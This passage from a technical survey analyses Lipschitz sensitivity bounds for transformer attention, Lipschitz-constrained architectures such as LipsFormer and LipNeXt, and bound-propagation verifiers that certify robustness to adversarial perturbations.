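The output still stays between −a and a. The lack of a Lipschitz constant means only that a tiny perturbation can move the output most of the way across that range. Linear attention on the same two tokens outputs a²x, whose slope is a² everywhere. Softmax attention has the same slope at zero, so it is no more sensitive than linear attention in this example.

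Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove the general result in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In self-attention, the query's own token is also one of the keys and values. This changes the slope in the example to 2a²/3 + 1/3, which still grows without limit as a increases. The slope depends on the attention-weighted variance of the tokens. The more spread out they are, the faster a small change in the query shifts attention from one to another. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't bound the slope. Kim and colleagues propose a different attention layer with a finite Lipschitz constant, but a standard layer also has one if the size of its tokens is bounded.

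### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Layer normalisation provides such a limit, because the length of its output depends only on learned parameters. Let R be the maximum length of a token, V the value matrix, and A the matrix that combines the query and key weights, so that the score of tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢ·Axⱼ. Let ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector.

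Suppose the attacker moves every token by a small distance of at most ε. Each value vector moves by at most ‖V‖ε, and so does any weighted average of them. Each score changes by at most about 2R‖A‖ε, because the query token and the key token can both move. The absolute changes in the weights add up to no more than the largest change in a score, and each value has length at most R‖V‖, so the shift in attention moves the output by at most 2R²‖A‖‖V‖ε. Adding the two effects gives

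change in any one output token ≤ ‖V‖·(1 + 2R²‖A‖)·ε

The inequality also holds for larger perturbations, provided that no token vector becomes longer than R. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) proves a bound of this form for multi-head attention. The bound does not depend on n, the number of tokens.

Other bounds do depend on n because they use a different norm. They measure the perturbation and the output by their Euclidean length over the whole sequence. If every token puts nearly all its attention on the same token and the attacker moves that token by ε, all n outputs move by about ε, and the combined change has length √n·ε. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant grows no faster than √n:

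Lipschitz constant ≤ √3·‖V‖·√(R⁴‖A‖²(4n + 1) + n)

They also construct inputs on which it grows this fast. The construction works for sequences far longer than any that BERT and GPT-2 process. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) lowers the upper bound to √n·‖V‖(1 + 2R²‖A‖), which is √n times the bound for one output token.

The table gives the values of these formulas for one head with ‖V‖ = 1 and R²‖A‖ = 100. The value 100 is near the bottom of the range for BERT and GPT-2, judging by the related quantity that Castin and colleagues measured in them.

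| Bound | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one token, Emadi | 201 | 201 |
| Whole sequence, Yudin and colleagues | 2,010 | 20,100 |
| Whole sequence, Castin and colleagues | 3,470 | 34,600 |
| Whole sequence, independent of length, Castin and colleagues | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Proven minimum for the worst case, whole sequence | 5 | 50 |

The bound in the fourth row is derived by treating the tokens as a probability distribution, which removes the dependence on n but introduces an exponential of 2R²‖A‖. It is the better bound only for sequences far longer than any that exist. The last row grows like √n, as the upper bounds do, but is about 400 times smaller than the best of them. The proofs therefore establish how sensitivity grows with length, but its size remains very uncertain.

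The right norm depends on the threat model and on how the classifier uses the final tokens. If the attacker can move every image patch by ε and the classifier uses one final token, or the average of all of them, the per-token bound is appropriate and no factor of √n arises. If the attack is instead limited by its total Euclidean norm across all patches, the per-token bound is still valid but pessimistic, because it allows a perturbation of that full size on every patch. Converting a result from one norm to the other can weaken it by a factor of up to √n, as Emadi notes. A claim that attention is "independent of length" may therefore depend more on the choice of norm than on the model.

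In BERT, sensitivity on real text grows more slowly than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues passed extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through the model and found that the local constants of its attention layers grew roughly like n^(1/4). At that rate, going from 25 tokens to 100 multiplies the constant by 1.4, compared with 2 for √n. In pretrained GPT-2, the growth was sometimes faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem holds R fixed, while the norm of GPT-2's tokens after normalisation was correlated with the length of the text.

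The inputs that did reach √n growth in BERT had one token at one point and all the others at a second point. Castin and colleagues built these inputs by hand, because gradient ascent found inputs with much weaker amplification. They fed them directly into an attention layer, so actual text may not produce such tokens. The n^(1/4) trend comes from ordinary text, which no attacker chose, so it doesn't limit the amplification an attacker could cause.

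### Using the attention pattern

The bounds so far ignore where the model's attention actually goes. Yudin and colleagues include it. For an input with token matrix X and attention matrix P, they bound the local constant by

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·m)

where m is the greatest sensitivity of softmax over all the rows of P. They prove that the sensitivity of a row is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its two largest weights. This is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally. It falls to 0.04 when one token has 98% and another has 2%, and to 0.005 when 196 tokens have equal shares. So attention is insensitive, by this measure, when it is either very concentrated or very diffuse.

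The formula can grow in proportion to n, which is worse than √n. But in tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ViT-L, a vision transformer that splits each image into 196 patches, it gave much tighter values than earlier bounds across the heads and layers. Its estimate of the softmax part was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier estimate.

A certificate has to cover the whole perturbation budget. One way to extend a local constant that far is to limit how much the attention pattern can change. *From Small to Large* (2025) shows that if moving the query changes no score by more than c, every attention weight stays within a factor of e^(2c) of its old value. The same argument applies if the keys move. With c = 0.1, a weight of 1% can rise to at most 1.22%. With c = 3, the factor is over 400, so knowing the original pattern is of little use.

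Yudin and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the sensitivity of softmax, which pushes attention to be either more even or more concentrated. The local constants measured at clean inputs fell considerably, but the models became only slightly more robust, evidently because an attacker can still find nearby inputs where the model is more sensitive. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a ten-step version of AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 6.9% to 12.0% for the best model. By comparison, Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer had 44.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 at four times that budget.

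Emadi describes the attention pattern differently. Divide the tokens into two groups, and let p(S) be the share of attention that one group S receives. Define

θ = 4 × the largest possible value of p(S)·(1 − p(S))

θ is 1 if some division of the tokens gives each group exactly half of the attention, and 0 if one token has all of it. Emadi proves that θ is exactly the maximum rate at which the attention weights can change. If no score changes by more than a small ε, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most θε. The worst attack raises all the scores in one group and lowers all the scores in the other. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 have θ = 1 because they can be divided into two groups that each contain 0.4 and 0.1. If one token has 90% of the attention, θ is 0.36.

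When attention is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, θ is 1, its maximum, but the measure that Yudin and colleagues use is only 0.001, because the two measures use different norms. Suppose an attacker raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. Each weight changes by 0.0001, and the sizes of these changes add up to 0.1, the same as the change in any one score. In Euclidean distance, however, the scores change by 3.2 and the weights by only 0.0032.

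Training rarely reduces θ, because θ is small only when one token has well over half the attention. Emadi followed three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters through 2,000 steps of early training. The largest weight in a row rose from 1% to 17% on average, but the median θ was at least 0.995 in every layer checked. A minority of rows did become much less sensitive. The θ values are lower bounds, because finding the most even split is as hard as a well-known partition problem. They show that attention is sensitive, but a robustness proof needs an upper bound on θ. Unless the attention pattern is known at every input within the budget, the proof has to use θ = 1, as the length-independent bound does.

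### How much one token can matter

Attacks on text replace whole words, so a limit on small movements is less useful than a limit on the total influence of one token. Suppose that every attention score lies between −B and B. A token receives the most attention when its own score is B and the other n − 1 scores are all −B. Its weight is then

e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)·e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1) ≤ e^(2B)/n

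*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) states the same limit. It is also the one-token case of the earlier formula for tokens that an attacker adds.

If the attacker replaces one token with another whose scores stay in this range, the output at any other position moves by at most this weight times the greatest distance between two values. With n = 1,000 and B = 1, the weight is at most 0.7%, so a single token has almost no influence. With B = 5, e^(2B)/n is 2,200%, which is useless as a bound because no weight can exceed 100%. The exact expression gives 96%, which is hardly better.

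The limit is informative only when 2B is less than the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same threshold for a relevant token, which needs a score advantage of about ln n to keep a fixed share of the attention. A model that must pick one fact out of a long document therefore has to allow large scores, which also let a planted token dominate the attention.

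According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), every transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores in all its layers, so each attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input gets longer. But the measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that tokens of the size found in BERT and GPT-2 could in principle have scores of 100 or more. With B = 100, the limit would become useful only for inputs longer than e^200 (about 10⁸⁷) tokens. Real text may produce much smaller scores, but a guarantee would need proof that no attacker can find text with larger scores.

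Like the earlier formula, this limit covers only one layer, and even a small share of attention may have a large effect. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that layer normalisation can restore a signal that attention has diluted. If the other tokens contribute almost nothing to the output, normalisation scales the diluted signal back up to full size.

### What depth and normalisation do

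When one layer feeds another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If each of 24 layers can amplify a perturbation by a factor of 5, the bound for the whole stack is 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A prediction with a margin of 10 would then have a certified radius of about 10⁻¹⁶, far below the rounding error of the model's arithmetic.

The true amplification is usually much smaller than the product of the layers' bounds, because multiplying them assumes that each layer receives the perturbation in the direction it amplifies most. For example, if two layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 5 and shrink another by a factor of 5, the product is 25. But if the second layer shrinks the direction the first stretches and stretches the direction the first shrinks, the two layers together leave the perturbation's size unchanged.

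Residual connections add a similar problem. A layer that adds its output to its input has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the added part. Emadi's example is a chain whose steps alternately add and subtract a fraction a of the current value. With a = 0.5, the rule gives a bound of 1.5 per step, or about 17,000 over 24 steps. Each pair of steps actually multiplies the value by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a perturbation shrinks to 3% of its size after 24 steps. The bound uses only the size of each step and doesn't account for the cancellation between them. An earlier version of Emadi's paper also made claims about how sensitivity scales with depth, but Emadi withdrew them after reviewers found an error in the derivation.

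Layer normalisation keeps R finite in every layer, whatever the earlier layers do. Without it, attention would have no finite Lipschitz constant. But R is still large: with a learned scale of 1 and no shift, a normalised vector of 768 entries has length √768, or about 28, so the factor R² in the bound is 768.

Normalisation can also magnify a perturbation. For arbitrary inputs, Emadi can bound the amplification only by the largest learned scale divided by √c, where c is the small number that implementations add to the variance. With a largest scale of 1 and the common setting c = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 316. The amplification comes close to the bound only for vectors whose entries are nearly all equal. For a vector with a standard deviation of 1, it is at most about 1.

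We can combine these numbers for one layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads of dimension 64. If every weight matrix has norm 1, each head has a bound of 1 + 2 × 768/√64 = 193, and all 12 together have a bound of 2,316. Normalisation before the attention and a residual connection around both raise the layer's bound to 1 + 316 × 2,316, or about 730,000, which is far larger than the factor of 5 in the first example. Twelve such layers give a bound of about 10⁷⁰, without counting the feed-forward networks.

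Knowing that the standard deviation stays near 1 would remove the factor of 316 from each layer. But whether it stays near 1 in a deep layer depends on the size of the perturbation reaching that layer, which the bound was supposed to provide. Software that certifies one trained model at one input can track both the standard deviation and the perturbation size from layer to layer.

### Perturbations carried through generated steps

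A language model that reasons step by step reads its own output back in, so a perturbation can grow over the steps as well as the layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model this with a hidden state h and a question x. Each step computes a new state f(h, x) from the old state and the same question, starting from h = 0. They assume that a change in the state grows by a factor of at most γ per step and that a change in the question adds at most C times its size. If the attacker moves the question by ε, then after K steps

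change in state ≤ [ A·γᴷ + C·(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ]·ε

where A is the amplification in the first step. They also assume that γ is less than 1, so old errors fade.

The formula implies that more reasoning steps make a model less robust, although the paper concludes that they make it more robust, but never completely so. The first step starts from h = 0 for every question, so only the question contributes and A can't exceed C. The expression therefore rises with K towards C/(1 − γ). With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and 2 in the limit. The theorem does establish that the error stays bounded however long the reasoning continues, as long as γ is below 1.

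That inequality applies to any architecture that meets the assumptions, but Wang and colleagues derive values of γ and C only for a single layer of linear attention in which one vector represents the whole question. Their formula for that case makes γ at least 2·R_x·R_h·s, where R_x and R_h are the greatest lengths of the question and state vectors and s depends on the training data. They measured typical lengths of around 60 and 150 in language models. At those lengths, γ can be less than 1 only if s is below about 1/18,000.

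An appendix extends the result to one softmax head, but the derivation omits the perturbation's effect on the values. If the query weights are all zero, every score is zero and the head outputs a plain average of the values, which still changes when the question does. The stated bound allows no change through attention in this case, so it can't be right.

The assumption of a Lipschitz constant is also doubtful for text, because a language model passes discrete tokens from step to step. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny perturbation can replace one with the other, so the next step receives a different word rather than a slightly different vector. If no token changes, the written reasoning carries no perturbation forward.

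Wang and colleagues asked four language models each question using many differently worded prompts and measured how much the answers varied. Answers varied more when the prompts differed more, with a correlation of 0.62, and less when the reasoning had more steps, up to a point. The benefit of longer reasoning may be real, but their theorem doesn't explain it. The prompts came from tools that try to improve accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who wants the worst prompt.

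### Why valid bounds seldom certify anything

Apart from the chain-of-thought result, the bounds in this section need no assumptions about training or data. They hold for both images and text, and for any weights, so after fine-tuning a model one only has to recompute the norms. If the bounds were tight enough, they could be combined with margins measured on a sample to give a robust-error guarantee, as described earlier.

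However, these bounds are still far from the values needed for certification. A budget of 4/255 per pixel on a 224-pixel colour image corresponds to a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. To certify a prediction with a margin of 10 at that distance, the whole network needs a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.16. If this is spread evenly over 24 layers, each layer can amplify a perturbation by at most 0.6%. A residual layer adds its input unchanged to its output, which already contributes 1 to the bound, so attention and the feed-forward network would have to share the remaining 0.6%.

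Ordinary training doesn't keep weights that small, and a transformer with such weak layers would probably learn little. A more promising approach is to redesign the layers so that their constants are small by construction. Another is to keep the trained model and bound it only near a given input, such as a single photograph, rather than over all inputs. The attention pattern, the standard deviations and the signs of the changes are all partly known there, and the bound can use them.

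## Transformers redesigned to limit their sensitivity

Instead of searching for a tighter bound on a standard transformer, one can replace the parts that make the bound large. The earlier bound on how far one attention layer can move an output token was ‖V‖·(1 + 2R²‖A‖)·ε. Here R is the greatest length of a token, V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key weights. Layer normalisation and residual connections enlarge this bound further. Each redesign controls some of these factors:

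| Source of the large bound | Replacement |
|---|---|
| R², because scores grow with the length of the tokens | Scores based on distance or cosine similarity |
| Division by a small standard deviation in layer normalisation | Normalisation that only subtracts the mean |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's constant to 1 | A weighted average of the layer's input and output |
| ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ | Weight matrices with a limited norm |

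### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant and proposed L2 attention as a replacement. It scores key k for query q as −‖q − k‖²/√d, so a token attends most to the tokens nearest to it.

In the earlier example, a token at 0 attends to itself and to tokens at a and −a. Standard attention weights all three equally, however far apart they are, which gives the output a slope of 2a²/3 + 1/3, or 67 for a = 10. With distance-based scores, the tokens at ±10 get almost no attention and the slope is about 1. The slope never exceeds 1.65 for any a.

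Kim and colleagues make queries and keys share one weight matrix to guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant. With separate matrices, a token's key can be far from its own query, so the token can again split its attention between two distant tokens.

The bound still grows with the number of tokens n, because many distant tokens can together outweigh a near one. It grows like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and like √n·log n in the Euclidean norm. For 196 tokens, heads of dimension 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the Euclidean bound for one head is about 24, compared with about 2,700 for a standard head on normalised tokens with 768 entries. Part of this difference comes from an extra matrix in L2 attention that shrinks the output at least eightfold in this case. Multiplying the output by eight would raise the bound to about 190.

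Kim and colleagues compared the designs on character-level language modelling, where a lower loss is better. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, the loss was 1.017 for standard attention, 1.024 for L2 attention, and 1.079 for L2 attention divided by its own bound, which gives the attention layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Standard attention failed to train beyond ten layers. Both L2 versions trained with up to 18 layers, and at their best depths the loss was 1.008 for the undivided version and 1.029 for the divided one. But adding a residual connection around a layer with constant 1 raises the constant to as much as 2, so the bound for sixteen such layers is 2^16, or 65,536, even without the feed-forward networks.

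Gupta and Verma (2023) applied L2 attention to vision transformers in *CertViT*. They note that its Lipschitz constants are still high, and that simply forcing them down makes the model hard to train and leaves clean and certified accuracy very low.

### Cosine scores and centred normalisation

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes more of the architecture. Its attention scores are the cosine similarity of query and key (their dot product divided by both lengths) times a scale factor. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so long tokens no longer produce large scores, but short vectors become sensitive to small perturbations. For example, a perturbation of size 0.002 can reverse a query of length 0.001, which flips the sign of its cosine similarity with every key. A small constant in the denominator limits this effect. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues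 warn in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that LipsFormer's official code may set this constant to zero, which would leave the model without a bound.

LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. In the earlier example, where layer normalisation turned a change of 0.04 into a jump from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), CenterNorm moves the vector only from (−0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, −0.01). Ignoring a learned scale, CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.

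In its residual connections, LipsFormer multiplies each layer's output by a small weight before adding it to the input. Newhouse and colleagues instead use a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·layer(x), where N is the number of layers. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole stack then has a constant of at most 1, whereas with ordinary residual connections the constant for 24 layers could be as large as 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

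According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), LipsFormer also controls the norms of its weight matrices at the start of training. It doesn't constrain them afterwards, so its Lipschitz constant can grow. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) points out that the LipsFormer paper reports accuracy on ImageNet but not a Lipschitz constant or robust accuracy for the trained model.

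### Language transformers with an enforced bound

After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues rescale each weight matrix or cap its singular values so that its norm stays below a chosen limit. They also remove layer normalisation and divide attention scores by d instead of √d. For queries and keys of norm √d, this keeps the scores between −1 and 1, while the usual division allows scores up to √d.

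They trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| LipsFormer | none | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
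| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a sensitivity bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a prediction with a margin of 10 has a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. The bound is so large because weight norms above 1 multiply across layers.

The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But the batch was ordinary text, so this measurement doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve.

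Even the bound of 10 gives little protection against changed words. The bound measures changes in embeddings and output scores by their root mean square, and each embedding has a root mean square of at most 1. Swapping one token for another can therefore move an embedding by up to 2 and the output scores by up to 20, which is more than enough to change the predicted token.

Smaller tasks are easier to learn under a tight bound. On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, better than a standard baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

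### Replacing attention with shifts

The best certified results for networks with a transformer-like layout come from removing attention. Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT divides each patch's features into groups and shifts some of the groups to neighbouring patches. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it can't amplify a perturbation. The other layers include CenterNorm and a residual convolution designed to have a tight bound on its sensitivity.

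*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines shifts with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound stays at 1 at any depth. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

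Both models mix patches the same way for every image. They have no queries, keys or attention weights, so their certificates don't cover softmax attention.

The table gives certified accuracy for a Euclidean budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) over the whole image. An asterisk marks models trained with extra artificial images. BRONet is a recent convolutional network. The figures for CertViT come from Menon and colleagues.

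| Model | How it combines patches or pixels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% | – |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 65.2%* | 35.8%* | 28.1% | – |
| BRONet | Convolution | 78.3%* | 49.1%* | 29.0% | 40.7%* |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 81.7%* | 55.2%* | 35.0% | 41.2% |

This budget is so small that, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. At a budget of 1, about seven times as large, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs. LipNeXt is also much larger than competing models, with two billion parameters on ImageNet compared with 86 million for BRONet. When the two are similar in size and trained without artificial images, they perform almost equally on CIFAR-10, with LipNeXt at 71.2% and BRONet at 70.6%.

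LipShiFT's certificates may also overstate its robustness. Menon and colleagues multiply the model's Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate (dropout switches off random activations during training). This is valid only if the network shrinks its activations by the same factor after training, which the standard dropout layer in PyTorch, the software they used, doesn't do. In one of their experiments, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this adjustment. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed above certified accuracy on all three datasets, which is consistent with the certificates but can't prove that they are valid.

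*Lipschitz Thinking* explains that the power method, a common way to calculate a matrix's norm, approaches the true value from below, so software that stops it early certifies too large a radius. Researchers who formally verified a certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an earlier method, GloRo. LipNeXt is trained in low-precision arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant of 1 also depends on rounding.

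### Have transformers caught up with convolutional networks?

In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* reported that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. It described Lipschitz-bounded transformers as better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

This claim is too strong if taken literally, because CertViT and BRONet both have certificates at the same radius. But CertViT certifies fewer than half as many CIFAR-10 images as BRONet, and almost none on Tiny ImageNet.

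That comparison mixes different training methods. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, make a fairer comparison by changing the layers within a similar overall design. A transformer with OLSA, an attention layer with a Lipschitz guarantee, certified 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights raised this to 62.6%, and their convolutional network reached 66.9%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 28.4%, 33.7% and 38.3%. They attribute the gap to the loose bounds of the available attention layers and the loss of layer normalisation.

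Models that use attention therefore still certify far fewer images at a given radius. LipNeXt would be an exception if it counted as a transformer, but it leaves out attention, the operation that makes transformers hard to certify. This comparison covers only certificates from Lipschitz bounds, not those obtained by adding noise to the input.

### Must low sensitivity cost accuracy?

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself limit accuracy. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 divides its constant by 1,000 without changing its predictions. But the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same. A model therefore needs large margins relative to its constant to get large certified radii.

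A classifier with limited sensitivity can in principle still be accurate if the classes are far enough apart. For example, if every image of a cat is at least 2ε from every image of a dog, a classifier can use half the difference between an input's distance to the nearest dog and its distance to the nearest cat. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is at least ε on every cat and at most −ε on every dog, so its sign classifies all of them correctly under any perturbation smaller than ε.

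Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that a transformer can come as close as desired to any such function. Their design keeps softmax and ordinary dot-product scores, but uses one matrix for both keys and values and subtracts the attention output instead of adding it. For two context tokens at a and −a, a layer turns the query x into

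x − η·a·tanh(ax)

The slope at x = 0 is 1 − ηa², which lies between −1 and 1 as long as η is at most 2/a². Adding the attention output instead of subtracting it would give a slope of 1 + ηa². In general, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query if η is small enough given the length of the longest key.

The theorem covers functions with a constant of 1 in the query and any chosen constant C in the context. If an attacker moves every token by up to ε, the output can therefore change by up to (1 + C)ε. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. It also covers only a single output score, which is enough for two classes but not more. Furuya and colleagues note that the safe value of η depends on the range of tokens reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate.

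Some experiments also suggest that much of the accuracy now lost by limiting sensitivity could be recovered. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple networks without attention to the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with sensitivity bounds of 15 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. Artificial training images raised the clean accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. Making LipNeXt four times as wide also raised both clean and certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes. More data and larger models would not improve both if low sensitivity and accuracy were already in direct conflict.

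Limiting sensitivity still lowers clean accuracy substantially on hard datasets. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt with the best certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for a budget of 1 has 41.0%. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer, which has no certificates, reaches 83.9%.

A more specific reason to expect a conflict in language tasks is that picking one fact out of a long document requires large attention scores. Newhouse and colleagues keep attention scores between −1 and 1 before any extra scaling. In that range, one token among 1,000 gets at most 0.7% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor would sharpen the attention but also raise the bound on sensitivity. This tradeoff may explain part of the fall to 21.2% accuracy, although the same model also had tight limits on all its other weights.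 Image classification depends less on singling out one patch, which may be why replacing attention with shifts lowers image classifiers' accuracy so little.

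## Computer-checked certificates for a single trained transformer

A verifier is software that searches for certificates for a trained model. Each certificate only has to cover the perturbed versions of one input, so the verifier's bounds can be much tighter than a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Most verifiers for transformers use a method called bound propagation.

### How bound propagation works

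The verifier starts from the range that the budget allows for each input coordinate. Layer by layer, it computes lower and upper bounds for every intermediate value, valid for all allowed inputs. The last value is the margin, and the input is certified if the margin's lower bound is positive.

The crudest version stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Suppose the margin is 0.6 + x − max(x, 0) and the attacker can move x anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Since x is at least −0.5 and max(x, 0) is at most 0.5, the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the verifier can't certify the input. This bound is too low because x can't be −0.5 and 0.5 at the same time.

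Linear bounds avoid the mistake by keeping x in the formula. Between −0.5 and 0.5, max(x, 0) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.25, which joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

margin ≥ 0.6 + x − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.35 + 0.5x ≥ 0.10

and the verifier certifies the input. The true minimum is also 0.10.

In a full network the verifier substitutes lines like this one through all the layers, until it has a lower bound w·x + b on the margin in terms of the input alone. For a clean input x₀, the worst case is then

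lower bound on the margin = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖

This formula made the proofs for linear attention possible. It gave the exact worst case there, but here it gives only a bound, because w and b come from the enclosing lines, which get looser as ε grows. A verifier finds the largest budget it can certify by repeating the calculation with different values of ε.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes the method as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. An attack gives a rough idea of how much it misses, because

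certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ size of the smallest successful attack

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius, there is a bug. If the attack needs a perturbation much larger than the certified radius, the result is harder to interpret, because the verifier may be loose or the attack weak. Test cases with known robustness, such as those in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, remove this ambiguity.

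### Why attention is hard to enclose

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It builds on CROWN, a bound-propagation method for networks in which every nonlinear step has a single input, like max(x, 0). Attention has nonlinear steps with more than one input, because it multiplies quantities that the attacker can change at the same time.

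For a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k that both lie between 1 and 3, the method of Shi and colleagues gives

q + k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ 3q + k − 3

At q = k = 2 the product is 4 and the bounds are 3 and 5. In general, the error at the midpoint is a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving both widths cuts the error here from 1 to 0.25. A score in a head of dimension 64 adds up 64 such products and divides by 8. If each had an error of 1, the score's error would be 8, which could change its exponential by a factor of about 3,000.

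The verifier next bounds the softmax. It encloses each exponential between two lines, sums these bounds, encloses the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. It then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values, which are also uncertain. Including the earlier query-key products, one attention layer contains three rounds of products, and the errors from each round carry into the next.

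Attention also makes every output token depend on every input token, so CROWN, which works backwards from the output, would have to store a matrix for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues compute bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through everything else, which reduces the number of matrices by a factor of the sentence length. On small models, each calculation took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180, and the bounds were almost identical.

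Their main experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four heads and vectors of length 256. They dropped the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which made the bounds tighter without much effect on accuracy. The attacker could move the embedding of one word. The table covers ten correctly classified sentences each from Yelp (business reviews) and SST (film reviews). It gives the average certified radius in the ℓ2 norm next to the distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction.

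| Layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: nearest harmful word | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Simple interval bounds would certify a radius of less than a billionth for three layers, which is too small to be useful. Even with linear bounds, the certified radius on Yelp is almost seven times smaller with three layers than with one, while the nearest word that changes the prediction stays about as far away. Most of the decrease therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than less robust models. This is uncertain, because an embedding that corresponds to no word might fool the deeper models at a shorter distance.

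Shi and colleagues report radii rather than the share of inputs they certified, so their results don't give a certified accuracy. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too difficult to verify with tight bounds.

### Exact answers for a different attention function

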